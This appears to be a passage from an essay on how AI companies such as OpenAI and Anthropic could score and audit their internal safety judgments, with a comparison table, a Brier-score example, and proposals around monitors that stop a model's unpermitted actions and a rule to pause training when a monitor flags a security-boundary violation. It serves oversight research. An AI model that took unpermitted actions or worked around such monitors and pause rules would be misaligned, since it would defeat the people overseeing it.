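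| Reviewers assess each part separately | Yes, claim by claim | Yes, with separate reports on abilities and safeguards | Yes, for each critical level |
| Reviewers record probabilities | Mostly in words | Mostly as levels, such as High and Critical | Mostly as levels |
| The company logs exceptions | It has published some failures to follow its policy | It has announced pauses, but rejected advice is not apparent | Not apparent |
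| Someone later scores the judgments | It grades its own safety goals | It has retested safeguards after an incident | Not apparent |

The companies may do more in private, but nobody has shown that their judgments are accurate, so outsiders cannot assume they are. OpenAI could publish how often its leadership rejects the Safety Advisory Group's advice, and whether the leadership's decisions are more or less cautious than that advice. Each rejection is an override, so the company could later compare how the group's advice and the leadership's decisions turned out.

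Anthropic has published a forecast and its outcome, but not the probability needed to score it. In February 2026, Anthropic had "moderate confidence" that its automated attacks on its own safeguards would match its bug bounties by January 1, 2027, and it reported reaching this goal on October 6. The forecast's Brier score would be 0.16 if "moderate" meant 60 percent and 0.04 if it meant 80 percent.

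OpenAI has a good opportunity to score its reviewers' predictions because it monitors Astra in use and stops actions the model may not have permission to take. Before each launch, the members of the Safety Advisory Group could separately predict how many times the monitors will stop the model in its first month and what share of those stops will be false alarms. OpenAI could check the predictions about a month after launch.

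Scoring of this kind could also reveal bias from commercial pressure. OpenAI has said that its September pause in training hurt its competitive position, and Amodei considers a six-week delay substantial when the leading US companies are often only a few months apart. Employees who all feel that pressure may underestimate risks together, and a noise audit among them would not reveal the shared error. If outsiders with the same file put a model's risk at 4 percent and employees put it at 1 percent, the gap alone does not show who is right. But if employees also keep predicting fewer safeguard failures than occur, the company has a reason to distrust their lower figure.

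OpenAI limits the effect of such pressure in one part of its work. When a monitor reports a likely violation of a critical security boundary during training or testing, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Staff still judge whether the alarm is real, but if they are unsure, they are expected to follow a rule set in advance.
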